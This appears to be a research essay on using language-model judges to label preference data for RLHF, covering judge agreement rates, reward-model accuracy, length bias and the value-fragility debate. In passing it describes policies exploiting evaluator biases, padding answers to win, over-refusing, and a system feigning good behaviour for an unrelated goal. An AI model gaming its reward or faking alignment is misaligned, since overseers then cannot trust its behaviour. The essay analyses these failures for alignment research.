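The two sets of figures aren't comparable. Lee and colleagues counted only pairs that the human rater had marked 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale, where the ends mean high confidence. The 2020 project ignored confidence and dropped only pairs on which someone was indifferent. Its pairs were also fairly close, since both summaries came from the same model. For another purpose, the project set a confidence threshold for each labeller, above which it expected the labeller to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. This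 suggests that a fair human figure for confident labels is around 80%, although the threshold differs from Lee and colleagues' filter. If so, the judge was probably about as good as a person, or slightly worse.

### What training on the labels produced

Lee and colleagues trained policies from PaLM 2 XS on each set of labels. New raters then compared the policies' responses with those of the baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scored the human-preferred response higher on pairs held back from training.

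| | Reward model, AI labels | Reward model, human labels | Policy, AI labels | Policy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (preferred to the baseline) | 74.2% | 79.3% | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue (preferred to the baseline) | 67.8% | 76.0% | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue (rated harmless; baseline 64%) | 69.7% | 72.1% | 88% | 76% |

Reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, by as much as eight points, yet the policies trained with them did as well or better. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result differs significantly from a tie.

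Part of the explanation may be that the accuracy test favoured human labels. The reward model trained on them was tested on more labels from the same source, so it could gain accuracy by learning those raters' habits. The people who judged the final policies may not have shared these habits. For harmlessness, they also marked each response as harmless or harmful instead of choosing the safer of two.

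Length inflated the gains over the baseline. Summaries from the policy trained on AI labels averaged 164 characters and those from the policy trained on human labels averaged 161, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated how preference varied with relative length and calculated that, at equal length, the policies would beat the baseline 59% of the time with AI labels and 61% with human labels. Length therefore accounted for more than half of each policy's advantage. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the general problem that human approval is used both to train the model and to test it, so failures in training and testing are correlated. If raters like long summaries, the policy learns to write them and scores well for it.

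AI judgment also influenced the policy trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues saved several versions of each policy during training and chose the final one partly by a language model's verdicts. This may have made the two policies more alike than their labels alone would have.

### A small gain in agreement and a large loss

Lee and colleagues tested whether agreement matters by training two policies on labels from the same judge with different prompts. On summaries, the judge agreed with human raters 76.1% of the time with a basic prompt and 78.0% with a detailed prompt that asked for reasons. Raters preferred the policy trained on labels from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

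This suggests that even a small gain in agreement can improve the trained policy, but the accuracy of the reward models is evidence against that. The reward model trained on the 78.0% labels matched held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the one trained on the 76.1% labels. The better policy was therefore trained against the less accurate reward model. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two policies. Each seems to come from a single training run, so some of the difference between them may be due to chance.

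In other results from the paper, agreement appears to have a much weaker effect. The table lists results for summarization policies, each trained on one source of labels through a reward model.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with human labels | Reward-model accuracy | Preferred to the baseline | After length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt (main experiment) | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
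| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt (prompt test) | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 L, basic prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| People (main experiment) | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| People (test of combined labels) | – | – | 74% | 67% |

PaLM 2 XS agreed with people about 15 points less often than PaLM 2 L, but the policy trained on its labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, more often than the policy trained on labels with 76.1% agreement. Small differences in the table mean little, because the top two rows apparently use the same recipe and still differ by four points. After the length correction, the four win rates for AI labels fall between 59% and 63%, and the two for human labels are 61% and 67%.

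The labels from the small judge, PaLM 2 XS, may have been more useful than its agreement rate suggests. On 56% of pairs, it chose the same position after the two responses were swapped. Averaging the two orders probably leaves many of these pairs with a label close to 50%, which gives the reward model little information but also does little harm. The agreement rate counts such a label as a full vote for one response, and often as an error.

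How the developer uses the judge can matter as much as how well the judge agrees with human raters. When PaLM 2 XS scored the policy's responses directly during training, with no reward model, raters preferred the resulting policy to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time (56% after length correction). The better prompt gave about the same advantage. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some of the judge's information and also becomes stale, because it was trained on the initial policy's responses and the policy keeps changing.

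### Two judges with the same agreement rate

The kind of error a judge makes can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose a policy writes candid, gentle and curt responses to people who ask about a eulogy, and people always rank candid first, gentle second and curt last. Two judges each match people's choices on 75% of pairs. The random judge errs at random on a quarter of each kind of pair. The slanted judge always prefers gentle responses to candid ones but makes no other mistakes.

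| Pair | Share of all pairs | Random judge matches people | Slanted judge matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and gentle | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Candid and curt | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Gentle and curt | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| All pairs | 100% | 75% | 75% |

A reward model trained on enough of the random judge's labels would score candid responses about 0.7 points above gentle ones, and gentle ones about 0.9 points above curt ones. The judge's errors shrink these gaps but don't change the order, so training still favours candid responses, as people would want. With a drift penalty of weight 0.1, as in the earlier example, a lead of 0.7 turns even odds between a candid and a gentle response into odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the candid one.

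A reward model trained on the slanted judge's labels ranks gentle responses highest, and the policy learns to give them. More of these labels would make the problem worse by reinforcing the wrong ranking.

In the simplest case, fitting the reward model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues explain. The regression gives weight to features that predict the label. Random errors cancel out because no feature predicts them, but the slanted judge's errors don't, because gentleness predicts them perfectly.

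The agreement rate also changes as the policy learns. Training with either judge stops the policy from writing curt responses, so eventually every pair consists of a candid response and a gentle one. The random judge still agrees with people 75% of the time on these pairs, but the slanted judge's agreement rate has fallen from 75% to 0%, even though the judge hasn't changed. A tester who measured agreement only on the initial policy's responses would miss this drop.

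Some practical evidence supports the idea that scattered errors do little damage. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but removing them made the reward model less accurate. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Taking the majority of three votes raised labellers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually collected one vote per pair so that it could label more pairs.

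Developers have also seen policies pick up a consistent slant in their training labels. Anthropic's earlier assistant learned to refuse controversial questions because the crowd workers preferred evasive answers. When Anthropic trained on AI labels for too long, the policy became overly harsh towards harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A judge that favours ethical refusals more than users do, as GPT-4o did in Pasch's comparison, could slant a policy in the same way.

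Anthropic drew the principle for each label at random, which may have protected it somewhat from the judge's biases. If one principle leads the judge to favour preachy answers and another leads it to favour short ones, mixing them makes part of the bias behave more like random error. The researchers found that using all 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one.

Human raters' errors can be biased too. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses an experiment on "unintended sophistry", in which a model trained on human preferences learned to exploit its evaluators' biases. The paper also argues that optimising a flawed reward can make a policy switch abruptly to a different style of behaviour. If so, a small change in the labels may have no effect on the policy or change it a lot, and a developer can't predict which from a single agreement figure.

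### Does reward-model accuracy predict the policy?

Later studies mostly leave out the judge and test whether an accurate reward model produces a good policy. To collect many comparisons, they tend to use another reward model in place of human raters, so their accuracy figures don't measure agreement with humans.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the labels at random for each. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each pairing they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it trained on the copy:

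(score after training on the copy − starting score) / (score after training on the standard − starting score).

All of these scores come from the standard. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and this measure was 0.61 for reinforcement learning and 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy doesn't change and the reward model picks the best of several responses. More accurate copies tended to give better policies, but copies with similar accuracy could give quite different ones. Wen and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy could exploit a copy's mistakes. The correlation might be stronger in ordinary training.

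The most informative pairs also depended on the method. Accuracy on pairs of top and middling responses best predicted how well the policy performed under reinforcement learning, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning result fits the eulogy example, where the policy soon stops writing curt responses and only the choice between candid and gentle still matters. It also suggests that agreement on tests like MT-Bench, where many pairs included an answer from a much weaker chatbot, may be a poor guide to the trained policy.

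*RewardBench 2* (2025), a broad test of reward models, also reports that accuracy is a good guide for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it calls high accuracy necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depends on the developer's training setup. It advises developers to copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained reasoning models with several rounds of reinforcement learning, also found that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench didn't always produce policies with higher scores on ArenaHard, a chatbot benchmark. A reward model with 7 billion parameters raised ArenaHard scores largely by making responses longer, while one with 72 billion kept response length much more stable. The paper suggests that once reward models score above 90 on RewardBench, their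 particular weaknesses matter more than another point of accuracy.

The newest and least encouraging result comes from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and used another reward model as the true standard. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate relation. But choosing the most accurate reward model is a poor way to find the one that produces the best trained model.

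Wen and colleagues may have found higher correlations because they created errors by reversing labels at random, and the number of errors should matter most when errors are random. The 13 reward models in the newer study each had their own weaknesses, some of which were probably slants. The studies also differ in their models, training methods and standards, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

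### Errors that do no harm and errors that help

Accuracy misses something else, because it records only which response scores higher. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push that training gives a response at each moment is

push = probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose a policy gives a candid response half the time and a gentle one the other half. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly, so both are 100% accurate on it. But the push towards the candid response is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the first model and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with the second, which is 40 times stronger. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) showed that, in general, training slows down if the reward model gives the policy's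 responses nearly equal scores. An accurate reward model can therefore produce a worse policy than a less accurate one in the same training time.

Shang and colleagues used the push formula to sort scoring errors by their effect. An error is usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training pushes the policy away from it. An error also matters little if the policy rarely generates the response, because the formula multiplies the push by the response's probability. Errors are harmful when a bad response gets the highest score. They are also harmful when a bad response gets a middling score and the policy generates it often, because training can then stall at that response.

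Some judge errors even improve the trained model. Suppose a policy gives candid responses 1% of the time, gentle ones 30% and poor ones 69%, and their true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44. The push towards each type of response is its frequency multiplied by how far its score is above the average, which is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for candid responses and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for gentle ones. Training therefore pushes the policy towards gentle responses about 26 times as strongly, even though candid ones are better. Once nearly all its responses are gentle, the average is close to 0.8 and every push is small. But if a judge wrongly scores gentle responses at −1, only candid responses score above the average, so training moves the policy directly towards them.

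Shang and colleagues proved that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best response starts out rare enough. Their proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt. The benefit is faster training, which matters because developers stop training at some point. Adding errors to a judge on this basis would be reckless, since whether an error helps depends on what the policy already tends to write.

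Their experiment on partial credit shows the same effect in a real language model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B requests with two formatting rules, one much easier to satisfy than the other. The model could end up learning only the easy rule when each rule earned half a point, but it could learn both when it earned a point only for satisfying both. The result varied with the rules, and half points sometimes worked better. A judge that scores responses against a rubric could create the same problem, even if it marks every item as a person would.

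Shang and colleagues also tried a corrected accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the less preferred responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation was also below 0.4.

Researchers disagree about which responses to test a reward model on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark may be misleading, because during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses. When Wen and colleagues tested accuracy on responses from the model they were going to train, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. But they used responses from before training, and the eulogy example suggests that the slant may appear only later.

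### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned whether AI labels cause the improvement at all. In popular training recipes of the time, a model first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on comparisons judged by GPT-4. The second step raised win rates by more than ten percentage points for most models. But GPT-4 also wrote much better answers than GPT-3.5, so Sharma and colleagues trained models only to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. These models did at least as well as the ones trained on AI labels. Adding AI labels after imitation of GPT-4 brought little or no further gain. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

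GPT-4 judged both the training pairs and the final results, which weakens the test. Sharma and colleagues chose this design to give AI labels every advantage, but GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers more highly than people do, so it may also have favoured models that had learned to imitate it.

The critique affects the 71% win rate that Lee and colleagues found, but not the tie between AI and human labels, since the policies trained on each started from the same baseline. That baseline was trained on Reddit summaries, and Lee and colleagues didn't test a model trained to imitate PaLM 2 L's summaries. Such a model might have matched the 71% win rate without training on any comparisons.

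The two studies conflict more directly on whether a judge can improve a model as capable as itself. Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI labels help when the judge is stronger than the model whose answers the policy first imitated. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments on helpfulness, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and raters still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. In that experiment, the judge scored responses directly during training, whereas Sharma and colleagues trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs. This could explain the difference, because a policy that keeps generating new responses may find better ones that a fixed set doesn't contain.

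Sharma and colleagues also found that the same procedure helps some models much more than others. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% when trained on comparisons of its own responses and 47.6% when trained on comparisons of Mistral 7B's. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. The win rate depended far more on which model was trained than on which set of comparisons was used, so a judge's agreement rate can't by itself predict how good the trained model will be.

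### Combining human and AI labels

Developers can combine the two kinds of label by having people answer some questions and a judge answer others. *Constitutional AI* used human labels for helpfulness and a judge's labels for harmlessness, to show that the method could work without human harm labels. The paper notes that it could have mixed both kinds of label for both questions, so its result doesn't show that a judge is better suited to harm than to helpfulness.

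Lee and colleagues pooled human and AI labels for the same question, but this didn't improve the trained policy. A summarization policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone. The difference wasn't significant, and raters had no preference between the two policies. The human dataset already contained about 92,000 comparisons, so extra labels may have had little random error left to cancel. If the judge had a slant, its labels would also have added that slant to the training data.

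Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI labels first, then collecting human comparisons of the resulting policy's responses. Human effort would then go to pairs from a policy that no longer produces obviously bad responses. The judge's agreement rate on the original pairs is least informative about these later pairs.

People can also label a sample and train a judge on it to label the rest. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) studies this method with a small model as the judge, and argues that a much more capable judge doesn't necessarily give much better feedback. The method should work well if the raters' errors are random, because the judge can average them out as a reward model does. But the judge also copies any slant in the sample to the labels it produces.

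A developer could instead let the judge label the pairs where its confidence is high and send the rest to people. This saves money if the judge's confidence reliably predicts its errors. It would fail with the slanted judge, which always favors the gentle response with high confidence.

### Looking for a slant before training

A tester can use the same data that gives the agreement rate to check whether the judge's errors are biased. Suppose a judge and human raters disagree on 250 of 1,000 pairs, and people choose the longer response in 60% of all pairs. In each disagreement, the judge picks the response people rejected, so if its errors were random, it would pick the longer response in about 40% of the disagreements. If it picks the longer response in 76% of them, the gap is about twelve standard errors, and a policy trained on these labels will probably learn to pad its answers.

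The tester can repeat this for warmth, confidence, disclaimers or any other feature someone can label. The check finds only slants the tester thinks to look for, and it can't show whether the judge or the raters are at fault. The tester should also repeat it during training, using the policy's newest responses, since a slant may affect few pairs at first and most of them later.

Lee and colleagues concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result. For a value-laden task, the evaluators should not be the people who supplied the labels. They should compare responses of similar length and answer separate questions about qualities such as honesty and kindness, so that a policy can't win just by learning what the original raters liked.

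## What agreement can and cannot show about a specification of human values

Training a policy using a judge and having people evaluate the policy shows how well the judge worked for that policy on those prompts. A high agreement rate seems to support a more general conclusion, that the judge might serve as a value specification because it gives the verdicts people would give. A value specification is a standard for which outcomes or actions are better, in a form developers can use to train or steer an AI system. The main reason to doubt this conclusion is an older argument that human values are complex and fragile.

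### The complexity-of-value argument

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argues that the future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail. Suppose a very powerful AI lacked only one human value. If that value were a dislike of repetition, the AI might find one superb experience and replay it forever. If instead it valued the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but didn't care whether anyone had actually done either, it would fill the future with pleasant delusions.

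Yudkowsky argues that boredom is a particular algorithm that evolution gave us, not a general feature of intelligence. An efficient optimiser would explore for a while and then keep repeating the best option it had found. More intelligence wouldn't change this, because the repetition wouldn't be a waste of time by the optimiser's own standards.

Complexity and fragility are separate claims. *Complexity of value*, an article that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, defines complexity as the amount of information an AI's preferences would need to contain for it to do the right thing without consulting people further. Fragility means that losing a small part of this information can ruin the result. The entry of the same name on the LessWrong forum's wiki compares fragility to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.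 Something can be complex without being fragile. For example, a stew recipe may run to two pages, but leaving out any one line usually won't ruin the stew.

Fragility is the bigger problem for judges, because an agreement rate is a count of correct digits.

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a shortened version of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, Yudkowsky calls the problem solvable, though not simply, and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and then refine them through reflection. A model trained on an enormous body of human writing looks at first like a step in that direction.

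### The reply from language models

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had gone a long way towards solving the specification problem. He distinguished an AI that merely understands human values, and might lie about them or stay silent, from a function that people can query. GPT-4 answered openly when people asked which outcomes were good, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as good as an average person's. He expected that people would soon be able to show a model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and use the answer as a "human value function" about as reliable as a human. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

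Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should consider alignment easier than they once did. He quoted MIRI's Nate Soares, who wrote in a paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a talk in which Soares compared a misaligned AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because its only instruction was to fill a cauldron.

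In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He considers accurate prediction theoretically straightforward and shaping a system's preferences hard. On this view, complex values matter because they make it harder to give a system the right preferences, and predicting human verdicts doesn't solve that problem. Another reply made a similar point about the broom, arguing that the difficulty lies in defining preferences that a system could maximise to complete even a small task without serious side effects, not in getting an AI to understand the word "fill".

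Barnett responded that he had claimed MIRI expected trouble getting an explicit, usable function, not that it expected AIs to misunderstand people. He argued that such a function now more or less existed. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also an explicit function, and nobody thinks it makes alignment easier. Others answered that phoning someone fails because that person is slow and lacks the context for the decision, whereas a model could be part of the system and check each decision as it arose.

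The commenters also disagreed about whether training can give a system the right preferences. One argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A system that misunderstands chemistry will make bad predictions about many things, but a system can be an excellent chemist without caring about human welfare. An opponent replied that training can penalise whatever developers choose, including bad conduct. The first commenter countered that a system might behave well because it believes this will serve some unrelated goal, and that training that rewards only behaviour wouldn't distinguish it from a system with the intended goal. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded in the same thread that the organisation should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the intended goal.

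A year later, Barnett stood by the post but said he had worded it carelessly. He restated his claim as that many writers had feared an AI would follow a slightly flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas current language models usually behave as their users intend. One reviewer of the post thought opinion really had changed. The reviewer wrote that people in this community thought in 2007 that it was impossible to extract even approximate human values safely and in a convenient form, and that language models had done it by 2023. Writers on AI safety were still linking to the post in December 2025.

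For language-model judges, it makes little difference who predicted what. Both sides accept that models can report roughly what people would say about ordinary cases, and the evidence on everyday dilemmas supports this, but they disagree about how valuable this ability is.

### Predicting, steering and acting

Part of the disagreement arises because three claims are easy to confuse: that a judge can predict human verdicts, that training on its verdicts can steer another system, and that the system will act on them. In the earlier example of the mother who wants to read her son's messages, a judge predicts well if it picks the response people prefer, which might advise her to talk to him first. Its verdicts steer well if an assistant trained on them gives other parents similar advice. If the mother then gives that assistant control of the family's phone account and asks it to keep her son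 safe, acting on the verdicts also requires it not to secretly install the monitoring software.

Agreement rates are direct evidence only of how well a judge predicts human ratings. The experiments that train a policy on AI labels test whether a judge can also steer behavior, and they partly answer the phone-call objection, at least for present systems. Nobody could phone a stranger for every label in a training set, but a judge can supply them all, and training on its labels does change how the policy behaves.

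A system may not act on what it has learned. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) survey 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They conclude that models' grasp of moral concepts far exceeds their moral behaviour, and that a model's understanding doesn't predict its conduct. They also suggest that, because checking an answer is easier than writing one, a model that understands morality could serve as a verifier and help train better behaviour.

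In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers whether GPT-4 was only faking its ethics. He finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises well from training, though he grants that this doesn't immediately show that systems smarter than people will be easy to align. Vojta Kovarik, commenting on the 2023 post, was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences, but saw the problem as making powerful systems care robustly. Such systems would need to have no competing aims, apply our preferences correctly in new situations, and keep doing so when they pursue their goals much harder.

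### From agreement to adequacy, step by step

Even if we set aside whether a system will act on the verdicts, it takes several assumptions to get from a high agreement rate to an adequate specification:

1. On a sample of comparisons, the judge's verdicts nearly always match those of human raters.
2. The sample resembles the comparisons for which developers will use the judge.
3. The few disagreements aren't unusually important.
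4. Knowing which of two responses is better is enough to guide the system.
5. What raters say is better is what the system should aim for.

If all five hold, the judge is probably adequate. The agreement rate establishes only the first.

#### Cases that the sample misses

A judge that matches human raters on all 3,000 comparisons in a test could still have a true disagreement rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of a perfect result, and it would disagree with raters about 10,000 times in ten million comparisons. Ruling out rates above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million comparisons without a mismatch.

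Real tests are less informative, because raters make mistakes too. If raters misjudge 5% of 3,000 comparisons, they will produce about 150 mismatches, give or take 12. Three serious failures by the judge would be too few to notice in that total, so someone has to read the mismatches to find them.

These limits apply only to comparisons drawn from the same source as the sample. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns a decision on behalf of someone who can't consent, such as a parent with dementia. A random sample of 3,000 will contain no such case about 74% of the time, so a judge that gets every one of them wrong could easily have a perfect record on the sample. Testers can address this by testing each kind of case separately, but only for the kinds they think of. For example, 300 cases about consent without a mismatch would put the disagreement rate on that topic below about 1%.

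The complexity argument is a reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar cases. According to *Complexity of value*, a system that learns to find the truth about many different problems will acquire a core of good reasoning that also works on new ones. Morality has no such simple core, so a system that gives good verdicts on three kinds of moral problem may not do so on a very different fourth. This is less worrying for language models than for a system trained on a short list of examples, because their training text covers an enormous range of human situations. It still matters for situations nobody has written about, some of which advanced AI may create.

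Test cases also differ from real ones because their writers have usually already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper among the 69 that made models find those facts in a raw stream of information. The others supplied the facts, which the survey compares to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A judge that reads "a mother secretly monitors her son" may give the same verdict as everyone else, yet fail to notice the monitoring in a hundred pages of emails and phone settings.

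Agreement on a fixed sample is also weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable when a policy is optimised for its scores, because the optimisation will tend to find responses that the judge overrates. It is equally weak evidence that the judge is reliable on work that neither it nor the raters can properly assess, such as a very large program, where they may agree only because both found the work convincing.

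#### When a few disagreements matter most

A judge that disagrees with people on 50 of 1,000 comparisons has an agreement rate of 95%. The rate is the same whether all 50 disagreements are about bullet points or all 50 are about consent. If only 50 of the comparisons depend on consent, the judge could disagree with people on every one of them and still have a 95% agreement rate.

A judge with a higher agreement rate can be the worse judge. Suppose the first judge's 50 disagreements all concern formatting, while a second judge has an agreement rate of 99%, with only ten disagreements, but in all ten it favours acting on someone's behalf without asking. If a tester counts a mistake about consent as 100 times worse than one about formatting, the first judge's errors add up to 50 and the second's to 1,000.

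The second judge fits Yudkowsky's description of a mind with nearly all of our values. Its error is also systematic, so a policy can learn it.

The damage done by the missing value depends on the system. A chatbot that undervalues consent will give some users bad advice, but they can ignore it, and the developer can retrain the model when complaints arrive. Yudkowsky's examples involve systems that reshape the whole future and that nobody can correct. *Value is Fragile* concedes that losing some values wouldn't be ruinous, and supports its claim that losing others would be with imagined cases rather than measurements. The argument is therefore most worrying for powerful, autonomous systems and is a weaker objection to using a judge to train a chatbot under supervision.

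Testers can address part of the problem by asking raters how serious each mismatch would be and reporting the serious ones separately. This adds another value judgment to the test, but counting every mismatch equally is also a value judgment, and a much less plausible one.

#### An order without distances

Pairwise verdicts rank responses but don't show how much better one is than another. The formula behind reward models turns the share of raters who prefer a response into a score difference, which reflects how consistently people choose rather than how much they care. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a correctly spelled response to a misspelled one, and 99% prefer a response that withholds a woman's address from her stalker to one that reveals it. Both pairs get a score difference of 4.6.

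Whenever a system has to take a risk, it needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are possible for the mother. The best is that her son tells her what is wrong, the middle one is that nothing changes, and the worst is that he stops confiding in her. Everyone, including the judge, agrees on this order. If she waits, nothing will change, but if she raises the matter tonight, the best and worst outcomes are equally likely.

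| | Best outcome | Nothing changes | Worst outcome | Average if she raises it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who finds the present bearable | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | Wait |
| Person who finds it nearly intolerable | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | Raise it |

The two people would give identical answers to every pairwise question about the outcomes, so a judge could match both perfectly without knowing what either would advise. A tester can ask people and the judge to choose between gambles, or to say how large a benefit would justify a given harm. People may find such questions hard and give noisier answers than they do to ordinary comparisons. But a developer who relies on scores from pairwise labels already assumes answers to these questions without asking them.

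#### What people say and what they would endorse

A rater's recorded verdict can differ from what they would say with more facts and time, from what would be good for them, and from what they owe other people. The woman with the eulogy might prefer the gentle response at midnight but wish the next afternoon that she had cut the quarrel over the house. If she rated the responses at midnight, a judge that predicted her later view would be scored as disagreeing with her.

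People's considered views are harder to specify than their views with mistakes corrected. Some people change their minds about what matters when they reflect, and their conclusions may depend on which arguments they hear first. Yudkowsky has proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a standard, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that asking a model for this answer doesn't remove the difficulty. If "smarter" or "wiser" can mean several things, someone still has to say which of them the model should imagine.

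Barnett regards this standard as an aspiration, and thinks an ordinary person's judgment is a fair test of whether the specification problem is close to solved. He points out that Yudkowsky's early example, a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building, was about capturing a normal person's judgments. He also quotes a later essay in which Yudkowsky says that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he means getting an AI not to kill everyone, rather than resolving moral dilemmas on which fairly reasonable people disagree. For that purpose, the gap between stated and considered views hardly matters, because people object to being killed even without reflection.

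The gap matters more if a judge will shape the everyday conduct of AI systems for a long time. In a society that accepted slavery, a judge that agreed perfectly with respectable opinion would have accepted it too. *Value is Fragile* calls for inheritance from "human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. Ordinary agreement tests don't measure these standards. A tester could do so by giving raters and the judge the same new argument about a case and checking whether both change their verdicts in the same direction. A judge that changed its verdict after every argument would fail this test, as would one that never changed it.

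### If there is no answer key

Snoswell and colleagues also argue that, outside extreme cases, moral questions have no ground truth that a tester could use. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they hold that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Yet 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed compared models' verdicts with some reference standard, and only ten assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

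A majority label doesn't solve the problem, because different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and nothing determines which way is right. The combined judgments can also be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent. Suppose a third response to the eulogy asks the woman what kind of help she wants, and three raters rank the responses as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
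|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Candid | Gentle | Asks first |
| Rater 2 | Gentle | Asks first | Candid |
| Rater 3 | Asks first | Candid | Gentle |

Two of the three raters prefer the candid response to the gentle one, two prefer the gentle one to asking first, and two prefer asking first to the candid one. A judge that matches the majority on every pair has an agreement rate of 100%, but its preferences form a cycle, so no response is best. A reward model can't represent a cycle because it gives each response a single score. With equal numbers of labels for the three pairs, the reward model fits them best by scoring all three responses the same. A policy trained on those scores would learn nothing about which response to give, even though the judge agreed perfectly with the majority.

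Snoswell and colleagues would instead test whether a model is reasonable, which is what people in a diverse society usually expect of each other. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Other people can then predict its responses and cooperate with it, even when they disagree. The stated reasons must also be the real ones, which none of the surveyed papers checked, though later work on explanations has started to. The survey also recommends testing whether a model recognises when it needs more information, which only three papers did. Another recommended test is whether the people it acts for can steer it towards their own moral outlook without pushing it into unreasonable verdicts.

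These would be useful tests, but testers would still need to compare models with people. Someone has to decide which verdicts are unacceptable, and the most practical evidence is what nearly everyone rejects. A tester could therefore keep the agreement rate for cases where nearly all raters agree. On contested cases, the tester could ask raters to mark every response they consider defensible and check that the judge's choice is usually among them.

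Developers also can't use a test of reasonableness to choose between two reasonable judges. If one always favours candour and the other always favours comfort, both might pass, and a developer who trains on either will still spread one outlook to every user. Letting users steer the model helps when a choice affects only them, but it doesn't help other people affected by the choice, such as a fifteen-year-old whose mother is steering the model.

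### What can be said for agreement

These objections all apply to human judges too. Nobody has checked any person's judgment on millions of cases, weighed every error by its seriousness, or confirmed that it matches what humanity would endorse on reflection. If tiny differences in values were always disastrous, no one could safely make important decisions for anyone else, since no two people have exactly the same values. Barnett's standard of doing about as well as a person is reasonable in this respect.

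There are still reasons to hold a judge to a higher standard than a person. One judge may label the training data for a system that talks to millions of people, so its mistakes are repeated far more widely than any individual's. People also share a biology and much of their upbringing, so it is safer to assume that a person who judges ordinary cases normally will judge strange ones normally too.

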